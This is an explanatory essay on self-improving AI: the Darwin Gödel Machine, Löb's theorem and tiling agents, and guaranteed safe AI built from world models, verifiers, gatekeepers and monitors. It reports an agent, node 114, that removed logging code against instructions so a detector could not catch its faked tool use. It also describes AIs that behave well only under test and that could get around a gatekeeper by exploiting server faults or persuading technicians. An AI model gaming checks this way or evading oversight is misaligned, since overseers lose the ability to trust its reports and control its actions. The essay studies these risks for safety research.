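Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the proof requirement. Their system makes a change and then measures the result. They argue that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system are beneficial. An extra testing tool, for instance, might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

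It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model stays fixed, and only the program around it changes. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
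3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on the benchmark and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent does not have to beat its parent to enter the archive. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded them.

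After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in Python projects, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents gained more precise editing tools and began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Both self-modification and the archive mattered. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes, and without the archive, one bad change hampered later ones.

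Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the agents had merely adapted to their tests. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although it had never seen Polyglot before. This is good evidence of real improvement, but some of the measured gain was probably luck. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, over seven points more than on the full set. A gap like this is expected after picking the highest of many noisy scores.

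In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its language model, which sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run. Their code added special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use, and the agent lost points. One agent reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another, node 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the fault remained. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector could not register the fault.

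Requiring a proof would not have prevented this, because deleting the markers did raise the score. A Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could have proved the rewrite useful and carried it out. People discovered the trick by looking at the code and comparing it with what they had wanted. They had time to do so because the agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive recorded every change.

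### Successors

Several later systems keep the name and the reliance on measurement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber co-authored, comes closest to the original idea. It rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, because an agent that scores well now may be a poor starting point for further changes. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has tested so far.

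The Red Queen Gödel Machine also changes part of the standard. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes its reviewer agent, which gives a judgement on each task before the full benchmark run and evolves together with the coding agent. In Schmidhuber's design, a new standard could replace the old one only after a proof that the new standard was better, as measured by the old one.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that AIDE², another self-improving system, keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. Zhang and colleagues saw more gaming when agents could read the checking code, which suggests that hiding the test helps. But node 114 gamed the check even though they had hidden the code from it.

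## Löb's theorem and why an agent cannot simply trust its successor's proofs

A system that requires proofs about new versions of itself, rather than judging them by testing, runs into Löb's theorem, which Steunebrink named as a possible obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) analysed this problem for MIRI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that its design, including its goals, repeats from one generation to the next. The difficulty they describe would remain even if the agent's goal had none of Bostrom's four weaknesses.

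### The missing step

Suppose agent A reasons in a formal theory T and performs an action a only if T proves Good(a), where "Good" is whatever standard its designers wrote. A is considering building B, a faster agent that follows the same rule in the same theory. Building B is an action, so A needs a proof in T that building B is good, which depends on what B will do later.

By examining B's program, A can prove:

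for every action b, if B performs b, then T proves Good(b).

To approve B, it needs a slightly different statement:

for every action b, if B performs b, then Good(b).

The missing step is that if T proves Good(b), then Good(b) is true. People who rely on T already believe this, since they would not use a theory they thought proved falsehoods. But A can use the step only if T proves it.

A cannot avoid the problem by working out B's actions in advance and checking each one. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), argue that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and use "Vingean reflection" to mean reliable reasoning about such a successor. The Alignment Forum's article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess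 computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it would play to win. A needs to prove an equally general claim about B.

### The theorem and its proof

The logician Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955. Write □p for the sentence "T proves p", which T can express as a statement about numbers if it includes enough arithmetic. The theorem is:

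if T proves □p → p, then T proves p.

In other words, T can prove that its proofs of p are reliable only if it proves p anyway. The argument relies on three facts about provability:

- If T proves q, then T also proves □q, because checking a proof is a calculation that T can carry out.
- T proves that □(q → r) and □q together imply □r, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of r.
- T proves □q → □□q, which expresses within T the fact that proofs can be checked.

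For any p, Gödel's method of building self-referring sentences also gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → p). Suppose T proves □p → p.

1. T proves L → (□L → p). It therefore proves □L → (□□L → □p).
2. Since T also proves □L → □□L, it proves □L → □p.
3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □L → p.
4. But □L → p is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T therefore proves □L, and by line 3 it proves p.

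Suppose T proved □p → p for every sentence p, as A's trust requires. Then T would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1, and from that every other sentence, true or false.

Restricting the trust to statements about safety does not help. If T includes "if T proves Good(b), then Good(b)" for every action b, Löb's theorem implies that T proves Good(b) for every b. A could then justify any action, including a catastrophic one, with a formally valid proof.

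The problem also remains for agents with limited computing power. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can search only for proofs of limited length. He used it to show that two programs in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate by finding proofs about each other. The programs can be written quite differently, whereas earlier schemes required them to be identical.

### Strength that runs out

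The simplest way to get a valid proof is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ together with an axiom, for each sentence p, that if T₀ proves p, then p. Build T₂ from T₁ in the same way. Löb's theorem does not apply, because each theory includes trust only in the one below it. Three agents could then form a chain:

| Agent | Its theory | Can it approve a successor by this argument? |
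|---|---|---|
| A | T₂ | Yes, if the successor B reasons in T₁ |
| B | T₁ | Yes, if the successor C reasons in T₀ |
| C | T₀ | No, because T₀ includes no trust in any theory below it |

The chain ends at C, which may still improve its surroundings but can never justify a general rewrite of itself. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives the example of an agent that starts with T₇ and can rewrite itself only seven times. Starting higher in the chain allows more rewrites, but each generation still accepts fewer proofs than its parent did, even though each rewrite is meant to be an improvement.

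The problem also affects the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself once it proves that doing so gives higher expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares treat a machine that leaves its code alone as one that rewrites itself into an identical copy, so even a machine that doesn't change has to trust a successor. The machine also has to prove that a rewrite is better than continuing as it is, but it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the continuing machine could find a "proof" in favour of any plan, and might happen to accept the best one. The present machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite does strictly better.

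Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its successor, but it does not make rewriting dangerous. An agent that cannot complete the required proof keeps its old code, which may be the safer outcome. The obstacle matters for safety mainly because developers who want a more capable system would be tempted to drop the proof requirement, or to let the agent trust its successor's proofs without noticing what else that trust permits.

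### Trust that postpones everything

Fallenstein and Soares also describe the opposite failure, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is for someone or something to press a certain button at some time. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. If it trusts its own future reasoning, it can argue that its next version will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so it may do nothing now. The same argument applies at every later step, and the agent never presses the button.

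An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. It cannot prove that its next version will press the button, so it presses the button itself. A satisfactory solution has to let an agent trust its successor without letting it postpone the task forever.

Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, partly to escape the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein found that this system was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form, so using probabilities does not automatically solve the problem.

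### Constructions that keep their strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered constructions that avoid the finite chain. One, known as "Marcello's waterfall" after Herreshoff, uses an endless series of theories, each of which includes trust in the next. An agent using it can keep building successors forever, but *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report on a MIRI workshop, notes that the agent falls into the procrastination paradox.

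Fallenstein later found an endless series of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory trusts the next one only about statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a computer can settle ψ(ℓ) for each number ℓ, such as "for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ". Many safety requirements have this form because a violation would show up at some definite time. "Someone eventually presses the button" does not have this form, since no finite wait can refute it, so the agent cannot use this trust to justify postponing the press. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of expected utilities can also take the permitted form if rewards shrink fast enough over time and the agent can compute them.

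The other main construction, parametric polymorphism, lets the successor use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ for a whole number that the theory leaves unspecified. The trust axiom is that, if κ is greater than zero, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose A must prove that its actions are safe for κ steps, and its successor B will act only on a proof that its own action is safe for κ steps. A can conclude only that B's action is safe for κ − 1 steps, but A's current step supplies the remaining one. If κ is zero, A has nothing to prove.

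The same device prevents procrastination. If the goal is to press the button within κ steps, the agent must allow for the possibility that κ is zero, in which case it cannot leave the press to a later step.

The workshop report, which uses the later name "model polymorphism", describes the remaining limits of these designs. A waterfall agent trusts its successors but not its exact self. It cannot prove that it will remain safe, so under a strict safety requirement it has a reason to replace or even destroy itself whenever it examines its own code. Model polymorphism removes that reason. An agent of this kind trusts a copy's future decisions, but it still cannot copy the present decision of an identical agent facing the same choice, even if it can prove that the other agent acts only on proofs.

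Memory raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. It can infer that it proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that the agent should be willing to act on "p is provable" as if it were p, without adding p to its beliefs. This solves the notebook problem, but not the problem of the copy or the original obstacle.

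A reader's comment on the workshop report argues that the agent should not trust the copy anyway. If a reliable predictor told such an agent that it was about to perform some action, the agent might infer that it must have proved the action safe, and then perform it without anyone having checked. The report now requires the copied agent to have reached its decision independently, which meets this objection but leaves the problem unsolved.

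### An implementation in a proof assistant

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements part of this theory in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). A proof assistant is a program that helps people construct formal proofs and checks every step.

They built a model of HOL, which MIRI calls "inner HOL", inside HOL itself, or "outer HOL". Each term of inner HOL has the same meaning as the corresponding term of outer HOL. Earlier work by Kumar and others had shown that whatever HOL proves is true in all its models. So when inner HOL proves a suitable statement, the statement is true in the model, and because the meanings match, outer HOL can assert it too. This gives a working rule of the form "if p is provable, then p".

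Löb's theorem still applies, so outer HOL needs the extra assumption that a "large cardinal" exists, which is an infinite set so large that the usual axioms cannot prove its existence. Inner HOL cannot reuse that assumption to justify a further step of trust, so the chain loses strength as before. Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals to implement model polymorphism, which allows repeated steps.

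Their work shows that a machine can carry out this kind of self-verification in detail, which was far from obvious on paper. It does not produce an agent that can act in an uncertain world, and it inherits the gaps in model polymorphism. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the research on Vingean reflection, acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends proof as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

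### Self-trust without certainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) replaced proof with probability. Its algorithm, a logical inductor, assigns every mathematical sentence a probability and revises it each day, like the price of a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets these prices so that no trader who buys and sells the bets using an efficient program could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

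The self-trust theorem shows roughly that, on the assumption that its probability for a sentence will be above 90 per cent on some later day, the inductor gives that sentence a probability of at least about 90 per cent today. It therefore defers to its better-informed later probabilities without having computed them. It also becomes almost certain that its underlying theory has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length, and that length can grow extremely fast from day to day.

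Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust, because the trust is approximate and never amounts to a proof that every future belief is true. It seems closer to how a sensible person trusts their own later judgement. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantees also concern beliefs about mathematics, so they do not by themselves determine which actions or successors an agent should choose.

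Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up that last question in *Understanding Trust*. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he had not shown that such agents would preserve their design. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their design, and it studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its observations. These are basic theoretical results and do not provide a method for verifying a present-day system.

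### Moving the proof out of the agent

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would tend to protect its goals from change, as the Gödel machine does, and to acquire resources and resist being switched off.

By 2014, in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro was proposing that engineers use formal methods to build limited but provably safe systems. Those systems would help people design somewhat more powerful ones, and so on through a series of stages. He called this the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes letting an AI use any method to write a program and a proof that the program meets human requirements. Other software and hardware would run the program only if the proof checks. The guaranteed safe AI proposals of 2024, which Omohundro co-authored,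 combine a similar check with an explicit model of the world.

In these designs, the part that has to be trustworthy can stay the same while the AI changes. The proof checker does not have to prove that its theory is sound, because people outside the system have already accepted the theory, much as mathematicians accept ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares had used a similar split within their agent, where an untrusted component suggests an action with a proof, and a checker either accepts the pair or falls back on a default such as doing nothing. Their difficulty began when the agent had to approve a new version of both the component and the checker.

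A checker can also be small enough for people to examine closely. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, describes a proof assistant whose logical core is about 400 lines of code, and he verified a detailed model of most of that core in HOL Light itself. Gödel's limit still applied, so he had to add a stronger axiom to prove the full logic consistent. But engineers can make such an assumption openly and only once, without adding a new one every time an AI improves. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, extended Harrison's proof to the rules for definitions and produced a verified implementation of the core.

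The AI that writes the proofs can then change without proving anything about itself. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) reports that language models already routinely rewrite the software around them and train on data they have generated. These changes require no theorem about successors if every version must submit its outputs to the same checker.

The obstacle would return if the AI were allowed to replace the checker after proving that the new one approves only safe outputs. If the new checker used the same theory, the AI would again have to show that whatever the theory proves is true. The AI could avoid this if it had to prove only that the new checker accepts no proof the old one would reject, because that is a fact about two programs and does not depend on the theory being sound. This requirement would allow a faster checker but not one with a stronger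 theory, which people would have to approve themselves.

Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to each modification. This may work well for changes to ordinary code under a fixed checker. If a modification could also change the checker or the programming language's semantics, the same distinction would determine whether the proof was possible.

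The problem also returns when an output is itself an agent. Suppose an AI asks permission to launch a fleet of autonomous machines, each of which acts only on proofs in the same theory T, and the specification covers everything the fleet will ever do. The checker then needs a proof that actions not yet chosen will be safe because they will be proved safe in T, which is A's original problem with B. Designers could instead require a proof that every permitted action leaves a safe default available, such as landing and switching off. People could then reason, outside T, that the fleet remains safe from one approved action to the next. If the AI had to make that argument itself, it would again have to prove that whatever T proves safe is safe.

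## Guaranteed safe AI as a model, a specification and a verifier

A proof checker outside the AI can stay the same while the AI changes, but people still have to decide what the proofs should be about. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose proofs about the AI's effects on the world. The position paper's seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. It describes a family of approaches that share three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

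Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the first system with separate components for the three jobs was arguably the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961. Dalrymple also credits the open agency model of Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. Drexler argues against handing a consequential task to one opaque agent. When people build a factory, they separate the roles of planning, deciding, doing the work and auditing it, and he wants the same separation for AI, even if equally capable systems fill every role.

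Dalrymple, who writes online as "davidad", had sketched a plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). AI systems close to human level would help build a detailed simulation of the world, and people would then train another AI in that simulation and verify that it avoids catastrophes there. He now considers that draft largely superseded by *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), his thesis for a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The joint paper came about after he, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and noticed how similar their separate plans were.

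### The definition

Under Definition 3.1 of the paper, an AI system is guaranteed safe (GS) if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. There may be one model and one specification, or a set or probability distribution of either. The definition adds three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
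2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof certificate (a record of a proof that a simple program can check), a bound on the probability of failure, or an assurance that an estimate will converge on the right answer as computation increases.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it should overstate the range of things that could happen, so that its errors are on the side of caution.

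The paper ranks possible versions of each component by how much safety they would give, and only the stronger ones qualify.

The verifier needs a world model because whether an AI's output harms someone depends on the machine's surroundings. Without a model, it can check only how the AI's outputs depend on its inputs, for example that a slightly altered photograph still gets the same label. Nora Ammann, one of the authors, explains in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this model is best thought of as separate from the AI. People can therefore inspect the model even if they can't interpret the AI.

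An appendix to the paper restates the definition in symbols. Let S be the set of possible states of the world, A the AI's possible actions and O its possible observations. Let Δ(X) be the set of probability distributions over X, and 𝒫(X) the set of all subsets of X.

- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a distribution in Δ(A), from which the AI draws its next action.
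- A world model m is a function from S × A to 𝒫(Δ(O × S)). It takes a state and an action and returns a set of distributions over the next observation and state.
- A safety specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, such as the probability that the policy injures someone.
- A verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m). It may return a range of values.

A GS AI system is then the combination of π, m, ψ and V, provided that V(π, m) lies in a permissible set, such as the numbers from 0 to 0.002.

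The world model returns a set of distributions because designers often have no good basis for choosing a single one. This is Knightian uncertainty, in which no single probability can be assigned. For example, the model can list many ways a person might behave without assigning each a probability, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for all of them.

The formal version leaves out the third criterion. It does not require m to resemble the real world, so every robot would count as safe under a model in which robots pass harmlessly through people. Only the informal wording of Definition 3.1 connects the guarantee to real accidents.

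### Why testing is not enough

Developers now judge the safety of AI models mainly by testing them. In an evaluation, as Dalrymple describes it, they put a finite set of questions to the model, estimate how often its answers are unsafe, and release it if the rate is low enough. In red-teaming, which he also describes, skilled people try to provoke unsafe answers, and the developers release the model if those attempts fail. Both methods can reveal faults, but finding none gives little confidence about inputs that nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

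Testing can still support an estimate of the failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, Dalrymple and colleagues would conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles on similar roads. The evidence for that figure is weak, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without failing. More test miles would give a tighter bound. But if other drivers get used to the cars and drive more aggressively around them, the earlier tests won't reflect the new conditions, however many miles they covered.

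Powerful AI makes this problem worse because it is likely to change its surroundings, which would soon put it in situations unlike any in the tests. It might also detect when it is being tested and behave well only then. Dalrymple therefore wants a limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour that holds for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions. Establishing such a limit takes a proof rather than a finite number of tests, just as the proof about insertion sort covered every possible list.

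This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a weaker one for proofs, because the aggressive drivers would also invalidate a proof whose world model left them out. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can be wrong, but reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. A world model, they argue, makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators can dispute them and a machine can check some of them during operation.

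The paper compares AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas fewer than 0.4 per cent now fail per decade, which the paper attributes to better theory. But bridges are an easier case, because engineers understand steel much better than anyone understands how people will respond to a new kind of machine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists quantitative guarantees among its research priorities but concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems will behave.

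### From proposal to action

In a GS AI system, the AI does not act on the world directly. A gatekeeper lets its output take effect only if the verifier has approved it. With proof certificates, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. People write the world model and the specification, with help from AI systems, and human experts audit both.
2. The AI proposes something, which may be a single plan or a complete policy for running, say, a power grid.
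3. Another AI searches for a proof that the proposal meets the specification in the world model. Nobody has to trust this second AI, because a small checker examines the certificate it produces.
4. If the certificate is valid, the gatekeeper admits the proposal. Otherwise the proposal has no effect, and developers can use any counterexample the verifier finds to improve the AI.

In Dalrymple's main version, the gatekeeper approves a whole neural network before deployment. This requires a proof that covers everything the network might do, which can be very hard to produce. He also considers a verifier fast enough to check each action as it comes up. Checking a single action is simpler, but the verifier may run out of time.

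Dalrymple deals with that risk by adding a backup controller, a simple program whose only job is to bring the system into a safe state and keep it there. Before each action, the verifier must certify that the backup controller would very likely still be able to do this afterward. If the verifier cannot certify an action, or takes too long, the backup controller takes over. It can very likely still make the system safe at that point, because the verifier certified this before allowing the previous action.

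The proof that this works is by induction. The system starts in a state from which the backup controller can recover. Each approved action leads to another such state, and if the verifier does not approve an action, the backup controller takes over while it can still recover. Recovery is therefore always possible. However, the verifier certifies only that recovery is very likely, so the small chances of failure add up over a long series of actions.

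This argument assumes that the world behaves as the model predicts. A runtime monitor checks that assumption by comparing incoming observations with the world model. If they don't match, the monitor disables the AI. Switching off is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in traffic, which the backup controller may first have to stop at the roadside. This backup has its own, shorter specification and a world model that makes weaker assumptions, so that it can still work after the main model has failed.

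Developers may also let the AI run only for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a shorter period makes verification easier because there is less behaviour to check.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot has to carry a package across a hospital. It can take a busy corridor or a quieter detour, and the specification allows at most a 0.2 per cent chance that it hits a person during the whole trip. (The figures in this example are invented.) The world model gives the chance of a collision at each step.

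| Route | Steps | Chance of a collision per step | Chance over the whole route | The gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 0.0005 | 1 − 0.9995¹⁰, about 0.50% | refuses |
| Detour | 30 | 0.00005 | 1 − 0.99995³⁰, about 0.15% | admits |

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several languages for safety specifications. One is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which the robot's specification is:

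P≤0.002 [ F≤30 hit ]

The statement "hit" is true in any state where the robot has struck a person. F means "at some point in the future", and the number attached to it sets a time limit, so "F≤30 hit" means that a collision happens within 30 steps. P is the probability of whatever is in the brackets, and the number attached to it is the highest probability allowed. The "tree" in the name is the branching set of futures that the world model allows from the present state.

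To check the formula, the verifier can work backwards from the end of the route. Let q be the chance of a collision per step and p(k) the chance of a collision when k steps remain. With no steps left, p(0) = 0. With k steps left, the robot either hits someone on the next step or gets through it and faces the other k − 1 steps:

p(k) = q + (1 − q) × p(k − 1).

In the corridor, p(1) is 0.0005, p(2) is 0.00099975, and p(10) is about 0.00499, which is above the limit. For the detour, p(30) is about 0.0015. The general solution is p(k) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, the expression in the table.

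The specification sets a limit and does not rank the routes that stay below it. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy a safety specification completely, because once it has done so it has no reason to keep optimising. A robot could never completely satisfy Bostrom's tightened version of the First Law, which required it to minimise the probability of harm. The detour and staying in the charging dock both satisfy the hospital's rule, so the aim of delivering the package has to come from the AI's task.

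The detour's approval is sensitive to the model. If the designers know only that its risk per step is between 0.00003 and 0.00007, the verifier must allow for the highest value, which gives about 0.21 per cent over 30 steps, and the gatekeeper then refuses the detour too. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step, a result proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 0.0001 and 30 steps this is about 0.997, so there could be a 0.3 per cent chance that the proof does not apply, which is twice the collision risk the proof was meant to establish.

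### What kind of control this is

The specification is direct in Bostrom's sense, since people write out explicitly what the machine may do. But Bostrom discussed direct specification as a way of choosing an AI's motives, and here the rule applies to the AI's output. The gatekeeper would block any plan that the verifier had not approved, even if the robot always preferred the corridor or wanted to run someone over. Dalrymple and colleagues make no assumption about how developers produced the AI or whether anyone understands it.

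This kind of barrier is a form of what Bostrom calls capability control, which limits what an AI can do, regardless of its goals. The runtime monitor resembles another form, the tripwire, which shuts an AI down when it shows signs of dangerous behaviour. Unlike a tripwire, the monitor mainly tracks the world rather than the AI.

The scheme also partly resembles domesticity, which confines an AI to a small range of activity. The robot's model covers a few corridors, and its specification concerns only collisions. On the podcast, Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, says the guarantee is about an AI system "in a specific narrow area". In Bostrom's version, the AI's own goals keep it within its domain, whereas here the gatekeeper does so even if the AI's goals extend further.

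GS AI is therefore a form of capability control that uses a direct specification to test what gets through. It is easiest to apply to the kind of restricted task recommended under domesticity. Bostrom's concession about particular situations also applies here, because a GS AI system needs a specification only for the situation in which people use it.

*Containment Verification* (2026) is an especially clear example of controlling only an AI's output. Its proofs represent the AI only by the action it emits at each step and cover every value that action could take, so the guarantee is the same for a helpful AI and a hostile one. The guarantee holds if the software matches its formal description and if the modelled events at the software's boundary correspond to real external effects. This approach does not require predicting the AI's behaviour, but the guarantee does not cover the further effects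 of an approved message or command.

In Dalrymple's workflow, the specification is less separate from the AI's motives. Developers also train the AI on cases that failed verification, so the specification influences what the AI tends to do. The guarantee still doesn't depend on this training working, because the verifier checks the result.

Muehlhauser and Helm warned that rules separate from a machine's goals become obstacles to those goals. A gatekeeper leaves the AI's motives unchanged, so the AI may have a reason to get around it, for instance by exploiting a fault in the server or persuading a technician to help. The proof covers only outputs that pass through the gatekeeper. Even a refused plan can affect the world if an engineer reads it to find out why it failed.

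A barrier also works only where people install it. Dalrymple hoped for an international consensus that the most powerful AI should run only inside systems with such guarantees. Ammann now directs the same programme, and in its 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she considers a timely consensus on this less likely.

### Whether the rules must be right the first time

GS AI best addresses the fourth of Bostrom's four weaknesses, the need to get the rules right at the first attempt. The specification is stored outside the AI, in files that people can edit, and the AI's goals do not protect the specification from changes. The Gödel machine, by contrast, had an incentive to preserve its initial utility function for as long as it ran.

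Expiry strengthens this answer because the AI needs a new approval to continue. If people do nothing, the permission lapses, so they don't have to notice a danger and switch off a system that may resist. After a near miss on the detour, the hospital can lower the limit or add a clause before the next trip. This restores some of the trial and error that Bostrom thought law had and an AI's rules would lack.

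The monitor can help even before a near miss. Suppose the detour's figure of 0.00005 assumes no more than two people on the route at a time. If a fire drill sends thirty people down it, the monitor detects that the assumption no longer holds, and the backup controller parks the robot.

The monitor can detect an error in the world model, but not an omission from the specification. If the detour passes through a ward where patients have weak immune systems, the robot may bring in an infection on its wheels. The specification covers only collisions, and the number of people on the route matches the model's prediction, so the monitor detects no problem. The robot may make hundreds of trips before someone traces the infections back to it.

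Risk accumulates each time an approval is renewed. At a 0.15 per cent risk of collision per trip, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 trips is about 78 per cent, even though the verifier was right to approve each trip. A limit per trip is therefore not enough to express how much risk a hospital would accept over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues consider longer periods when they suggest that society set limits on how often accidents of a given size may happen per year.

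A short approval does not shorten the effects of what the AI does, either. Imagine that the robot leaves its trolley at the top of a ramp on step 30, and that the trolley rolls into someone on step 35. The formula is satisfied, because it counts only collisions within 30 steps. The third criterion of Definition 3.1 rules this out by requiring the model to include all relevant future effects, but that takes back some of the saving in effort that a short approval was supposed to bring. A better specification would require the robot to finish in a safe state:

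P≥0.998 [ ¬hit U≤30 parked ]

The sign ¬ means "not" and U means "until". With probability at least 0.998, the robot must park within 30 steps and hit no one before it parks. If "parked" means that both the robot and the trolley have their brakes on, this closes the ramp loophole.

Some acts have no safe state to finish in. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may synthesise. If it wrongly approves a pathogen and the pathogen escapes, expiry prevents further approvals but does not undo the escape. They also propose an AI that designs climate interventions, whose effects could outlast any approval period and might become worse if people stopped the intervention suddenly. For such acts, the relevant clause of the specification has to be right before the AI acts, as Bostrom said.

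Dalrymple's requirement that the backup controller can always recover excludes only those irreversible acts that lead outside the safe region the designers have defined. If they forgot to account for pathogens in that definition, a state in which one has escaped counts as safe. Almost any action changes something permanently, even if it only uses up a battery or marks the floor, so the designers can't forbid every irreversible change and must instead write down which ones matter.

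## What a safety specification says and who writes it

A formula can express a limit on collisions because people mostly agree on what a collision is. Infections, insults and lost livelihoods are harder to express this way. Dalrymple and colleagues rank eight ways of producing a safety specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked, regardless of how likely it is to work.

| Level | What determines acceptable behaviour | Example |
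|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A chatbot released without any stated standard |
| 1 | A pool of human judges, who follow their intuitions | People rate a sample of the chatbot's answers |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A language model applies Asimov's laws |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | The hospital robot's limit on collisions |
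| 4 | Logical formulas that contain learned components for human concepts | A limit on the chance that anyone is in pain, with a neural network to recognise pain |
| 5 | Formulas that AI systems write in parts, with people auditing every part | A driving code made of hundreds of short AI-written rules |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | A definition of physical injury that covers every machine in a hospital |
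| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | None exists |

Davis's rule about admirable dead people belongs at level 2, because its meaning depends on how the machine interprets their biographies. Level 3 specifications are already ordinary in engineering, where people write them for drones that must stay inside a safe region and for the software in medical devices.

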